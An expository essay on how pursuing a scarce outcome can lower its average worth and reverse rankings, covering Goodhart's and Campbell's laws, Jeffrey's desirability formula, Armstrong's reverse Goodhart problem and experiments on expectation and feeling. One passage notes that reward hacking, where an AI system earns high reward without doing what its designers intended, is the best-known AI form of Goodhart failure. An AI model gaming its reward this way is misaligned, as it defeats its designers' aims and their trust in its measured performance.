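# How pursuing a valued outcome can lower its worth and reverse the ranking of outcomes

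## What the pattern is and where the idea comes from

When people work hard for a scarce and valuable outcome, they can make it common and less valuable. A familiar example is the university degree. Imagine a country in which one adult in twenty holds a degree, most of them after years of serious study, and employers pay graduates well. More school-leavers enrol because of the pay, new colleges open to take them, and some of the new students pass by cramming or picking the easiest course. A generation later, half of all adults hold a degree, and employers expect less of a graduate than before. A school-leaver who would once have done better with a degree than with an apprenticeship may now do better with the apprenticeship.

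An outcome here is a described result, such as "holds a degree", that can come about in several ways. Its worth is the average value of those ways, weighted by their probability, so the worth of a degree can fall just because more people earn it by cramming. Pursuit is any effort or selection that makes an outcome more probable because somebody values it. In the pattern, pursuit raises an outcome's probability, the outcome's worth falls, and it may then rank below one it used to outrank, which is called a rank reversal.

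The reversal does not follow from the other two parts. Suppose a degree is worth 10 and an apprenticeship 6 on some scale of value. If the spread of degrees lowers the degree's value to 7, the school-leavers who pursue it are still right to prefer it. The order changes only when the degree loses more than 4 relative to the apprenticeship. In general, the difference between the two outcomes' losses must exceed the initial gap in their value. An argument for choosing something else therefore has to show that the outcome has lost enough worth to rank below the alternative.

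"Degrees are worth less now" can also mean several things. Crowded lecture halls may have made the education itself worse. Or graduates may know as much as before, but the degree has become weaker evidence of ability because it no longer separates able people from the rest. Or the degree may never have raised pay as much as it seemed to. If early graduates earned well because they came from rich families, later graduates found out how little the degree had been adding. Better teaching would help with the crowded lecture halls but not with a pay gap produced by family money.

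The pattern seems to have no standard name, and no well-known work seems to describe all of it. Its parts developed in separate literatures, including the economist Fred Hirsch's writing in the 1970s on "positional goods", which lose worth as they spread. The best-documented part concerns numbers that people first use to observe something and then to control it.

### Campbell, Goodhart and Strathern

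Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, published versions of his law from 1969 onwards. He argued that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will distort the process it is meant to monitor. He compared Chicago's vote count with its census. People distrusted the vote count despite its elaborate precautions, yet trusted the census, which had hardly any. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes, while very little had depended on the census until recently.

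Campbell also described police departments that were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes that they solved. Officers could raise it by not recording some complaints. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick found that burglars caught in the act could bargain for lighter sentences by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, including some that he believed they had never committed. In Texarkana, private contractors who were paid according to disadvantaged children's gains in test scores taught the children answers to items on the final test. Campbell concluded that when test scores become the goal of teaching, they lose their value as indicators and distort the education itself, which is the outcome they are supposed to indicate. He conceded that his support for both claims was mostly anecdotal.

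Charles Goodhart came to a similar idea from monetary policy. In his memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalled that the Bank of England had assigned him to find out whether incomes and interest rates could predict how much money people in Britain would hold. In 1970 the answer was yes, both for narrow money and for broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits. A colleague at the Bank judged the equations that made these predictions good enough to guide policy, but events soon led Hacche to re-examine that judgment in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*. If the equations held, interest rates alone could keep money growth in check, and in 1971 the Bank used that argument to remove direct limits on bank lending.

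The equation for broad money failed within a couple of years. In 1972 and 1973, broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could account for. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart put much of the blame on the reform, which had freed banks to compete. They offered such attractive rates on large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and putting the money back into a bank. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of his 1975 conference paper, called the experience of running the new system "troublesome and at times unhappy".

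The 1975 paper states the law in a footnote that Goodhart later called jocular: a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". His memoir drops the "tend to", which makes the claim much stronger. Goodhart had better evidence for the law than one British boom. The equation for narrow money kept working in Britain, and across most developed countries in those years, the equation that broke down worst was nearly always the one for the central bank's preferred measure of money. Bad luck alone would not explain such a regular pattern. However, Goodhart was making a remark at a conference and did not present it as a test.

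Most people know Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The sentence comes from *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), a paper on the spread of audit through British universities. Strathern credited the idea to Keith Hoskin, who had put Goodhart's point in similar terms the year before. Her example was the 2.1, the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get a 2.1, the less anyone can learn from it about a particular student. This would be true even if every student had learned more than students did a generation earlier, so her example is only about the degree's value as evidence of a student's performance. Goodhart was writing about governments and statistical relationships. Strathern's wording isn't limited to either, which helps explain why it spread and why people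 now use it for several different failures.

### Proxies and the four variants of Goodhart's law

Later writers on AI restated the law in terms of a proxy, a measure that someone uses in place of their true objective. According to *Goodhart’s Law*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site with a strong interest in AI, a proxy stops being a good proxy once it becomes the target of optimisation pressure. Optimisation pressure is how strongly somebody selects or steers towards outcomes that score highly. The entry gives the story of a Soviet factory that was graded on the number of shoes it made and soon turned out large numbers of tiny, useless ones. Campbell had cited research on Soviet production quotas for a similar effect, in which nail factories made the largest nails when their target was total weight and the smallest when it was the number of items.

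In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe a "regulator" who cares about a goal G but can see only a metric M, and who accepts only states of the world in which M reaches some threshold. Raising the threshold increases the selection pressure. They distinguish four ways in which the link between M and G can then fail, all of which go by the name Goodhart's law.

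- Regressional: the metric equals the goal plus some noise, so anyone who selects for a high metric also selects for noise. The applicant with the best exam result is probably able, and was probably also lucky on the day.
- Extremal: selection pushes into a region where the usual relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limits, so its highest readings go with more damage than the ordinary relationship would predict.
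- Causal: the regulator's own action changes the relationship. An energy planner who fills a windy district with windmills may slow the wind that made the district attractive.
- Adversarial: other people with goals of their own respond to the metric. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, whereupon some people bred cobras for the money, and the country ended up with more of them than before.

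Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra story only "supposedly" historical, and it is best to take it as a parable.

The variants differ in how much harm they can do. Regressional error is unavoidable with any imperfect metric, but in the simple model it only makes results worse than the metric suggests. Applicants above a high cut-off are less able than their scores suggest, but still abler on average than applicants below it, and the top scorer is no worse a choice than the runner-up. This is the mildest form of the claim that an outcome "was never as good as it looked". The cobra bounty did more harm because it increased the number of cobras, which officials wanted to reduce, so doing nothing would have served them better.

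Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. This definition does not specify what happens to the goal. If a teacher alters the marks in her register, they become useless as a record of learning, but her pupils know as much as they did before. Many Goodhart effects are therefore losses of evidence, and a separate argument is needed to show that anything got worse. Goodhart's law is also too narrow to cover the whole pattern, because an outcome can lose value when people pursue it directly, without a proxy. When everybody drives to the same quiet beach, for example, it is no longer quiet.

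Manheim and Garrabrant single out AI, as does the LessWrong entry, because the damage grows with the effort put into optimising the proxy, and a capable machine can put in a great deal. The best-known form of the problem in AI is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted.

### Why prized outcomes start out rare

The pattern needs an outcome that is uncommon at first. This is less of a coincidence than it may seem. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to put a number on how far an outcome has moved from what chance would give. List all the outcomes that could have happened and rank them by preference. Count those that are at least as good as the outcome that did happen, divide by the total, and take the negative base-2 logarithm of that share:

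optimisation power in bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and somebody achieves the best one. The share of outcomes at least that good is 1/1,024, or 2 to the power of −10, so the result measures ten bits. Any outcome in the better half measures at least one bit, and an outcome that only one in a million would match measures about twenty. Each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved.

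An outcome near the top of someone's ranking is almost by definition rare, in the sense that few outcomes are as good or better. But many valuable things are common. Breathable air, for example, is already there by chance on the surface of the Earth, so nobody there pursues it. People mostly pursue outcomes that would seldom happen without their effort.

An outcome's initial rarity also determines how much its later worth depends on the pursuit. Suppose an outcome happens by chance in one of every 1,024 cases, and pursuit raises that to 128. If the chance cases still occur, pursuit accounts for 127 of every 128 instances, and whatever made the outcome valuable when it was rare now describes less than one per cent of them. If the outcome had started at one in two, pursuit could have supplied at most half of the instances, even by making the outcome certain.

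One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that the number reflects the size of the space of possibilities more than anything about the optimiser, and leaves out how many attempts the search took. Another pointed out that a process which climbs the only hill in a landscape can score the same as one that finds the highest of many peaks, though the second looks far more capable. Yudkowsky replied that he meant to measure how improbable a result is, and that effort is a different quantity. He also granted that nobody can calculate the figure exactly for most real problems. It depends on a prior judgement about how likely each outcome would be if no one were trying. That judgement is hard to make for an outcome like "holds a degree", so the measure is good for reasoning about scarcity but poor for reporting how scarce a particular outcome is.

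### Diminishing utility and the paradox of hedonism

Two older ideas resemble this pattern but differ from it in ways that are easy to check. The first is diminishing marginal utility, which means that each further unit of a good adds less for a person who already has some. A thirsty walker values the first glass of water highly and the fifth hardly at all. Pursuing the water hasn't changed it, so a second thirsty walker who arrives later will enjoy a first glass just as much. When many people pursue degrees, however, a newcomer gets less from a first degree than earlier graduates did, and someone who graduated thirty years ago may find that her own degree has lost some of its value. The difference is therefore whether a first unit is still worth as much to someone new as it used to be. A change in ranking is not enough to distinguish the two patterns, because after five glasses the walker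 will also prefer bread to water.

The paradox of hedonism, which the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick discussed at length, is that people who aim too directly at pleasure tend to miss it. Trying hard to fall asleep works the same way. In both cases pursuit makes the outcome less likely, whereas the graduates and the beachgoers all get what they went after. If pursuit has made the outcome rarer, the case is an example of Sidgwick's paradox. Some cases fit both patterns, depending on how the outcome is described. A man who tries to be happy by filling his diary with parties will go to more parties and probably enjoy each of them less. The outcome "goes to a party" has become more common and worth less, while "is happy" may have become rarer.

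## How an outcome's average worth falls as it becomes more probable

There is an exact formula for the worth of an outcome. It comes from *The Logic of Decision*, a book by Richard Jeffrey, an American philosopher who worked on decision theory, the study of how beliefs and values should combine in a choice. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, states it as a sum over possible worlds, where a world is a complete description of how things could be:

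Des(A) = Σ V(w) × P(w | A)

Des(A) is the worth of an outcome A, which Jeffrey calls its desirability. V(w) is the value of world w, and P(w | A) is the probability of that world given that A is true. Each way for A to be true therefore counts in proportion to its probability.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a version of the formula that works with any list of ways A can be true, as long as they exclude one another and together cover every case of A, so there is no need to list whole worlds. One could split "it is raining" by whether one goes to the beach, or by how many millimetres fall per hour. For "holds a degree", two ways are enough here, by study and by cramming.

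An average can't be higher than the best thing in it or lower than the worst. Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, calls this the "Averaging Slogan" and states an axiom that makes it exact. If two ways exclude each other, multiply the worth of each by its probability and add the results, and the sum is the worth of "one or the other" times its probability. Suppose, then, that A has probability p and worth W, and that pursuit adds further ways with probability q and average worth u. Dividing by the new total probability gives

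new worth of A = (pW + qu) ÷ (p + q)

This lies between W and u, so A's worth falls exactly when the new ways are worse on average than the old ones. Greater probability doesn't lower its worth by itself. If the new students worked as hard and learned as much as the old ones, a degree would still be worth W however many people had one, unless its value depended on how few others had one.

The calculation leaves the old ways of getting the degree unchanged and changes only the mix, so the degree loses value only as evidence. If the education also gets worse, W itself drops and the degree loses more value. Because Jeffrey's probabilities are a person's degrees of belief, W can also drop in her estimate alone, if she learns that degrees were never as good as they looked. *The kinematics of belief and desire* (Bradley 2007) develops models of preferences that change because beliefs change. The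 examples below assume that people know the true frequencies.

### The point at which the ranking reverses

Let B be an alternative with worth b, where b is less than W but more than u. A ranks below B when (pW + qu) ÷ (p + q) is less than b. Multiplying both sides by p + q and collecting the terms gives the threshold:

q > p(W − b) ÷ (b − u)

Suppose one in ten adults in a country has a degree. If value is measured as useful skill, with 0 for someone with no qualification, a degree earned by study is worth 9, an apprenticeship 5, and a degree earned by cramming 0. The threshold is 0.10 × 4 ÷ 5 = 0.08.

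| Probability that cramming adds | Probability of a degree | Average worth of a degree | Rank against an apprenticeship (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 9 | above |
| 0.08 | 0.18 | 5 | level |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 3 | below |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.9 | below |

The degree has lost its lead while more than half of all graduates, ten in every eighteen, are still people who studied.

The threshold is proportional to p, so it takes few crammers to reverse the ranking of a rare outcome. If only one adult in a hundred had a degree at first, crammers amounting to 0.8 per cent of adults would be enough. When the outcome is already common, a reversal may be impossible, because q can't exceed 1 − p. If six adults in ten had earned a degree by study and all the others crammed, a degree would still be worth 5.4 on average. With these values, a reversal is possible only if the degree's initial probability was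 below 5/9.

The result depends just as much on how bad the new ways are. If a crammed degree were worth 4, the threshold would rise from 0.08 to 0.40. If it were worth 5 or more, the degree could never fall below the apprenticeship, because every way of getting one would be at least as good. For the ranking to reverse, many of the new ways must therefore be worse than the alternative, not just worse than the old ways.

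### When the fall is a real loss

Before the crammers arrive, the degree's probability times its worth is 0.10 × 9 = 0.9. Afterwards, with q at 0.20, it is 0.30 × 3 = 0.9, so degrees contribute as much skill to the country as they did before. If cramming taught people a little, so that a crammed degree was worth 2, the average worth of a degree would drop to about 4.3 and it would still rank below an apprenticeship, but the total contribution would rise to 1.3. The total can therefore rise even when the average worth falls and the ranking reverses.

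Whether anyone is worse off depends on what else the pursuit changed. If the effort of cramming takes the equivalent of 1 unit of value from each crammer, the country is 0.2 worse off. Cramming may also displace something better. If all the crammers would otherwise have become apprentices, the loss is 0.20 × 5 = 1.0, which is more than degrees originally contributed. Other people may also be relying on the degree as a sign of skill. An employer who keeps hiring graduates because they used to average 9 will now get 3, when apprentices would have supplied 5. An employer who notices and switches to apprentices still gets 4 less per hire than before the crammers came.

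The complaint that "degrees are worthless now" can easily mix up these costs. It is mostly about the average worth of a degree, which matters to someone choosing between a graduate and an apprentice without knowing more about them. Someone deciding whether the country should have fewer students needs to know the total worth of degrees and what the crammers would have done instead.

### Why fully specified outcomes never change places

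One could object that nothing has really been reversed, because only the vaguely described outcome "holds a degree" has changed in worth. A degree earned by study was worth 9 throughout, a crammed degree was worth 0 throughout, and the apprenticeship has stayed between them. The formula supports this objection. Schwarz calls the values of whole worlds an agent's "basic values", and they don't depend on probabilities, because a world can come about in only one way and so has no mix of ways that could change. Any outcome described in enough detail keeps its rank as long as the person's basic values stay the same.

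This is correct, and it means that when an outcome falls below its rival, one can either switch to the rival or describe the outcome more precisely. Suppose the employer can test graduates to find one who has studied, which she had no need to do before pursuit began. With q at 0.20, one graduate in three has studied, so she must test three on average to find one who is worth 9. That beats hiring an apprentice as long as each test costs less than about 1.3. If every adult had a degree, she would have to test ten on average, and each test would have to cost less than 0.4.

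But the objection doesn't remove the problem, because no one can choose among fully specified outcomes. Leonard Savage's decision theory, the main rival to Jeffrey's, requires outcomes that are specific in every way that matters to their value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "I drink lemonade this weekend", which is too vague because lemonade is better on a hot day. The outcome has to include the weather, and then perhaps whether a friend who loves lemonade is there to share it. Savage's theory also requires preferences over every possible pairing of outcomes with states of the world, including an act that produces "lemonade in hot weather" when the weather is cold. More detailed outcomes create more of these nonsensical acts. Jeffrey's theory avoids them by letting people evaluate a choice as they see it. Its standard theorem even assumes that every outcome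 can be divided further, for instance by how a coin would land, so no outcome is ever completely specified.

In practice, people are limited by what they can choose and what they can observe. A school-leaver can choose a degree course but can't ensure that they'll have a good teacher and finish just as employers start hiring. An employer can see from an application that someone has a degree, but not how much they studied. In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz attributes all Goodhart failures to ignorance or limited computation. Somebody who knew every relevant fact about an action, its target and how the target is measured could in principle work out the best action and always avoid such failures.

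Mateusz also describes a failure that explains why sensible people use descriptions that later mislead them. An agent may learn a causal model that would have stayed accurate if the agent had not acted on it. Strictly, the action can't change the true causal structure, so the model must have left something out, but the omission did no harm until the agent acted. Similarly, "holds a degree" was a good description when nearly every graduate had studied, and adding "by study" would not have helped an employer. The missing detail became important because people pursued the degree, and by then employers were used to relying on the shorter description.

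### The reverse Goodhart problem

More seriously, the formula doesn't require the new ways to be worse. For example, the first patients to have a new surgical operation might do badly because surgeons are still learning, with results averaging 4 on some scale. Demand for the operation then gives surgeons practice and adds twice as many cases, with an average of 7. The operation's worth rises from 4 to 6 and overtakes that of a drug treatment worth 5, which is also a rank reversal, but a welcome one.

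In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, Stuart Armstrong makes the same point about proxies. He separates two claims that people often merge under Goodhart's law. The first, that maximising a metric M raises the true goal G by less than maximising G would, is true by definition or nearly so. The second is that, as somebody optimises hard for M, G first rises more slowly than M and eventually falls. Armstrong argues that this second claim is substantive, and false for many pairs of metric and goal.

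His proof starts with any pair for which the claim is true, with M and G roughly equal in ordinary circumstances, and defines a new goal, G′ = 2M − G. In ordinary circumstances G′ is also roughly equal to M, so M looks like an equally good proxy for it. But wherever G is lower than M, G′ is higher by the same amount. If M rises from 10 to 20 while G drops from 10 to 4, G′ rises from 10 to 36, more than twice as fast as M. So whenever pursuing a proxy undermines one goal, it serves another better than expected.

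In an earlier essay, *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong had pointed out that if the gap between goal and proxy is as likely to go one way as the other, its expected value is zero, and an agent that knows only the proxy should maximise it without restraint. Caution makes sense only if the agent already has reason to think the gap is harmful.

Several readers thought that the mirror-image goal was a cheat. If G is human flourishing and M is a country's GDP, then G′ is twice GDP minus human flourishing, which nobody wants. Armstrong answered that G and G′ are symmetrical, since G equals 2M − G′, and that given M each is about as hard to define as the other. One reader replied that a marksman picks a target and then aims at it, usually a little off, whereas choosing G′ is like painting a new target around the place where he happened to aim. In other words, M is a guess at a proxy for G, but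 G′ contains M by construction. This seems to explain why G′ is an unlikely goal, but it shows only that a proxy will probably miss its goal, not that missing it leaves things worse than before.

Another reader tried to supply the missing step by arguing that hard optimisation takes the world far from the circumstances in which people observed the proxy working. A correlation in familiar circumstances is no reason by itself to expect one in unfamiliar circumstances, so the goal's value should drift back towards its average. The exceptions are cases where the proxy and the goal are linked for some independent reason. An object's mass, for example, will track its number of protons and neutrons under almost any conditions. Likewise, if the welfare of the worst-off person increases without limit, average welfare must do so too. This supports Armstrong's own example of a benign proxy, in which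 someone who cares about total or average welfare uses the rule "do the best for the worst off". The argument also requires that things were better than average to begin with, because otherwise drifting back to the average would not be a loss.

A third reply was that Goodhart's law describes what people have observed. Measures that become targets keep going wrong, and nobody seems to have a list of measures that went unexpectedly right. But people investigate failures and rarely write up a target that did more good than they had hoped, so the record is probably biased toward failures. If harmful cases really are more common, there should be a reason for it.

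### Why the added ways are usually worse

One possible reason is that people use the easiest ways of reaching an outcome first. Someone who wants a chemistry degree but doesn't care about learning chemistry will avoid a demanding course and take the easiest route, which is often easy because it leaves out the learning. Easier routes aren't always worse. A clearer textbook makes a degree both easier to earn and more useful, but improvements like that tend to run out.

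*Constructing Goodhart* looks for a simple model in which optimising an approximate target does worse than not optimising at all, which turns out to be surprisingly difficult. Regressional error alone won't produce one, since pushing a merely noisy metric harder still helps on average. The essay therefore looks at how inputs produce value in a Soviet nail factory, where the economic value of the output depends on the number, size and strength of the nails. Adding machines affects only the number, so counting nails is a fine way to decide how many machines to buy. Changing the mould also affects size, so the count can be misleading for that decision.

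Even then, a push for more nails does harm only from certain starting points. If the factory's mould produced giant useless nails, a smaller mould would improve both the number of nails and their size. Everybody in a factory can agree on a change with no drawback, so the essay argues that most real factories have probably made such changes already. They are then at a Pareto optimum, where improving one thing means worsening another, so making more nails means making them smaller or weaker. That may still be an improvement overall if the factory had put too much weight on quality, but continued pressure for more nails will eventually take it past the best balance between number and quality.

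A commenter on *All I know is Goodhart* gives a numerical example of a similar case. Someone's welfare is x + 2y, but y has always been 10, so she has never noticed that it matters and tries to increase only x. She starts with x at 2 and welfare at 22. Both x and y draw on the same resources, which limit x + y to 20. Until x reaches 10, she is using spare resources, and her welfare rises to 30. After that, each unit she adds to x takes a unit from y, which is worth twice as much. Her welfare is back to 22 when x reaches 18 and drops to 20 when x reaches 20, which is less than if she had done nothing. If the resources had been fully used at the start, her welfare would have fallen from the first step.

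The assumption that people make free improvements first is plausible, but the essay offers no data for it. It is least likely to hold where a practice is new and people are still discovering what works, as with the surgeons.

The other assumption is that an outcome is valuable only if many conditions hold at once. Suppose a degree is useful only if it meets ten conditions, from sound teaching to honest exams, and a new way of earning one preserves each condition with an independent probability of 0.9. All ten will hold only about 35 per cent of the time. New ways are then likely to be worse even if nobody is cutting corners, because more changes would damage a good thing than improve it. Armstrong accepted in the comments that this fragility could explain why people expect harm, but added that the effect might be much weaker with different underlying variables.

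Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a more exact version, using a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020. In this model, the true value of a state depends on several features, the proxy includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. Maximising the proxy then drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because any resources spent on those features could go to the included ones instead.

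Whether maximising a proxy is worse than doing nothing depends on the starting point. In Neth's example, the features are happiness and beauty, true value is their sum, and the proxy is happiness alone. Resources allow at most about 3.32 of each, or about 4.25 of one and none of the other, so maximising happiness gives a total of about 4.25. That is a loss if the world began with 3 of each, for a total of 6, but a gain if it began with 2 of each, for a total of 4.

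The first kind of world meets Neth's condition for harm, which he calls Actual Balance. The condition requires that some feature missing from the proxy is now above its minimum, and that every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. A university department that counts publications meets it if its papers currently have some significance and no number of insignificant papers would make up for losing that significance. When the condition holds, maximising the proxy is certain to end in a state worse than the present. Neth's result does not establish how quickly this happens, so counting publications may improve the department's research for a long time first.

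## Worth measured against expectation

A student who has passed every exam for years is hardly excited to pass another. The new pass is as useful to her as any earlier one, and she earned it in the same way, so the average-worth formula gives it the same value. But it no longer improves on what she expected, and an outcome's value relative to expectation can fall just because the outcome has become likely.

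Jeffrey's scale of desirability can measure the loss. Jeffrey set the desirability of a tautology, a statement that must be true, such as "she will pass or she won't", at zero. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, call this choice natural because everyone already knows that a tautology is true, so hearing it is no news. On this scale, an outcome has positive desirability if it would be good news and negative desirability if it would be bad news, a reading that Savage suggested to Jeffrey. An outcome's news value is how much better one would expect things to be after learning that it was true than one expects them to be now.

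Suppose an outcome A has probability p, and things are better by d on average if A is true than if it isn't. "A or not-A" is a tautology, so the news values of its two halves, weighted by their probabilities, must add up to zero:

p × V(A) + (1 − p) × V(not-A) = 0

V stands for news value. Since V(not-A) is lower than V(A) by d, one can replace it with V(A) − d and solve:

V(A) = (1 − p)d and V(not-A) = −pd

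Suppose passing is better than failing by 10. If the student has a 10% chance of passing, a pass has a news value of 9 and a fail has a news value of −1. At 90%, the values are 1 and −9, and at 99% they are 0.1 and −9.9. The news value of a pass falls as passing becomes more likely, but it is always 10 higher than that of a fail. Bradley and Stefánsson give the example of surviving the day. Most people would not be excited to learn that they will, but they would be devastated to learn that they won't.

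The calculation assumes that d stays the same while p rises. If crammers make the average pass less useful, d falls too. Suppose p goes from 0.1 to 0.5 while d goes from 10 to 6. The news value of a pass drops from 9 to 3, but it would have dropped to 5 even if d had stayed at 10. Anyone who judged passes by how welcome they are would overestimate the damage done by cramming.

### How a smaller prize can become the better news

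An outcome can fall below another outcome in news value, though not below its own opposite. Suppose a woman is waiting for two letters. One may offer her a job, which would be worth 10 to her, and the other a flat, which would be worth 4. She gives the flat a probability of 0.5. The two answers are independent and their values add, so getting both would be worth 14.

The flat's news value is 0.5 × 4 = 2 throughout. The job's news value depends on how likely she thinks she is to get it. The last two columns of the table give the average worth of each outcome, with getting neither set at 0.

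| Probability of the job | News value of the job | News value of the flat | Average worth of the job | Average worth of the flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 2 | 12 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 12 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 13 |

The order changes when the job's probability passes 0.8. The average worths change order at the same point, so the reversal doesn't come from the zero of news value moving as expectations rise. The job's average worth hasn't fallen, but the flat's has risen above it, because if she gets the flat, she now very probably has the job as well. The job alone is still worth 10 and the flat alone 4.

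If a friend could guarantee her one of the two and leave the other to chance, she should ask for the flat once the job's probability is above 0.8. At 0.9, a guarantee of the job would gain her only 1 on average, while a guarantee of the flat would gain her 2. But if she had to give up one to be sure of the other, she should keep the job. Giving up a 0.9 chance of a job worth 10 would lose her 9, far more than the 2 she would gain from a guaranteed flat. The outcome with the higher news value is therefore the one she would gain most from making certain, but it may not be the better one to have.

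It doesn't always show where effort would gain the most, either. If an hour's work raises either probability by ten percentage points, the hour is worth 1 if she spends it on the job and 0.4 if she spends it on the flat, whatever the starting probabilities. The job also needs her continued attention if its probability is high only because she keeps preparing for the interview.

### The dispute over invariance

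Philosophers disagree about whether the desirability of an outcome should depend on its probability. The dispute goes back to an argument that the American philosopher David Lewis published in 1988 against a thesis he called Desire-as-Belief. According to the thesis, a rational person desires an outcome A exactly as strongly as she believes A would be good. On a scale from 0 to 1, her desire for A equals the probability she gives to A being good.

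Lewis combined this with a second assumption, Invariance, that learning that A is true does not change how desirable A is. If both assumptions hold, learning that A is true can't change the agent's probability that A is good either. A and "A is good" must therefore be independent for her, but Lewis showed that they can't stay independent as she learns more.

To see why, suppose a woman thinks there is a probability of 0.5 that the council will build a road and 0.5 that the road would be good, and treats the two as independent. The four possible combinations are then equally likely. A reliable friend tells her that at least one of the two statements is true, which rules out only the combination in which both are false. The road would be good in two of the remaining three cases, so her probability that it would be good rises to 2/3. But it is good in only one of the two cases in which the council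 builds it, so her probability that it would be good if built is still 1/2. Desire-as-Belief and Invariance together require these two probabilities to be equal, so she has to give up one of those assumptions or the standard rule for updating beliefs. Lewis chose to reject Desire-as-Belief.

Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance instead. Lewis was working within Jeffrey's theory, in which the news value of an outcome goes to zero as its probability goes to one. Learning that an outcome is true must therefore change its desirability, unless it was neutral to begin with. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that Socrates argues similarly in Plato's *Symposium* that people desire only what they do not already have. Economists, too, often measure a desire by what somebody would give up to satisfy it, and nobody should give up anything to bring about something they already know to be true.

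Lewis argued for Invariance by considering cases described so fully that the description includes what is good in them. He thought the value of such a case follows from its description, whatever anyone currently believes. His example was a world in which pain is the only good thing and everyone is about to suffer it forever. He said he valued this case highly, because pain is good in it, but thought it wildly improbable. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that such a description would have to include a statement about its own goodness, and that believers in Desire-as-Belief need not accept statements of that kind. For example, someone can think it would be good if it rained tomorrow without having a view on whether it would be good for rain to be good.

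But Bradley and Stefánsson don't defend Lewis's version of the thesis. They imagine that two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen off a boat. Someone who is almost certain that saving Ann would be good must, by Desire-as-Belief, assign saving her a desirability close to 1. Saving both friends seems about twice as desirable, but the probability that something is good can't exceed 1. They conclude that any workable version of the thesis must allow for degrees of goodness.

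Schwarz, replying to an earlier paper by Stefánsson, argues that the dispute over Invariance is about the choice of a scale. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, one with value 1 and the other with value −1, and someone learns that she is in the worse one. If the values of the worlds stay fixed, that world's desirability is still −1, and Invariance holds. If tautologies must stay at zero, the scale's zero point shifts so that the world's desirability becomes 0. Schwarz compares the choice to that between Celsius and Fahrenheit, and notes that Jeffrey made much the same point in 1977.

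This seems right about the ranking of worlds, and Bradley and Stefánsson agree that a change in probability does not alter that ranking. The choice of scale still matters to Lewis's argument, which requires the values of worlds to stay fixed. It also matters when someone compares news values from different times. In the earlier example, the job's news value fell from 9 to 1 because the woman expected more, which is not evidence that the job became worse.

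Schwarz mentions two everyday tests that support different scales. Suppose two independent things are worth $5 each. Someone who already has one would pay $5 for the other, which fits a scale whose zero moves. But he thinks a fixed scale fits better if desirability is how happy a person would be to learn that something is true, because someone who supposes she has one of the things would picture herself enjoying both. Experiments on how people feel about wins and losses give some support to each scale.

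### How expectation changes the pleasure of winning

In *Decision Affect Theory*, Mellers, Schwartz and colleagues (1997) asked 67 Berkeley students to play a series of gambles on a computer. Each gamble appeared as a pie chart with a spinning pointer. The students could win between $5.40 and $56.70 in some gambles and lose a sum in that range in others, and the alternative was always zero. After each result, they rated their feelings from −50 (extremely disappointed) to 50 (extremely elated).

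A $56.70 win got an average rating of 46 when its probability had been 0.09, and 36 when it had been 0.94. Surprise also made losses feel worse, with an average rating of −45 for an unlikely loss of $56.70 and −35 for a likely one. The effect was large enough to reverse some rankings. An unexpected win of $5.40 felt better than an expected win of $9.70, and an unexpected loss of $17.50 felt worse than an expected loss of $31.50. Most of the students showed these reversals individually.

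In a second experiment, with 47 students, most gambles had two nonzero outcomes. Students rated an $8 win 26 on average when the alternative was losing $32, but 0 when the alternative was winning $32. Some students therefore felt no better about winning $8 than others might about breaking even.

Mellers and colleagues explain the results with a formula that has two parts. The first is the utility of the outcome itself. The second depends on the difference between the outcome and its alternative, and they multiply it by 1 − s, where s is how probable the outcome seemed to the person. This second part has nearly the same form as news value, (1 − p)d. If feelings depended on news value alone, the pleasure of winning $56.70 would have almost vanished at a probability of 0.94, but it fell by only about a fifth. The students seem to have responded to the size of the win on a fixed scale and adjusted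 that response up or down for surprise.

The stakes were lower than these figures suggest. Mellers and colleagues told the students that their wins and losses were real, but also that they would earn about $5 in total and could not win more than about $8. In the end, everyone received $6. The students saw the probabilities on a computer display, so the experiment provides little evidence about expectations that people form for themselves.

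Shepperd and McNulty (2002), in *The Affective Consequences of Expected and Unexpected Outcomes*, tried to make the result more personal. They told 90 psychology students about an enzyme deficiency that leads to severe pancreatic disease. The students learned afterwards that the deficiency was fictitious. Half heard that students were at high risk and half that they were at low risk. Each then took a saliva test and opened an envelope containing a result the researchers had assigned. On a mood scale from 6 to 42, students who received good news averaged 36.1 if they had expected bad news and 32.7 if they had expected good news. Those who received bad news averaged 23.3 if they had expected it and 20.1 if they had not.

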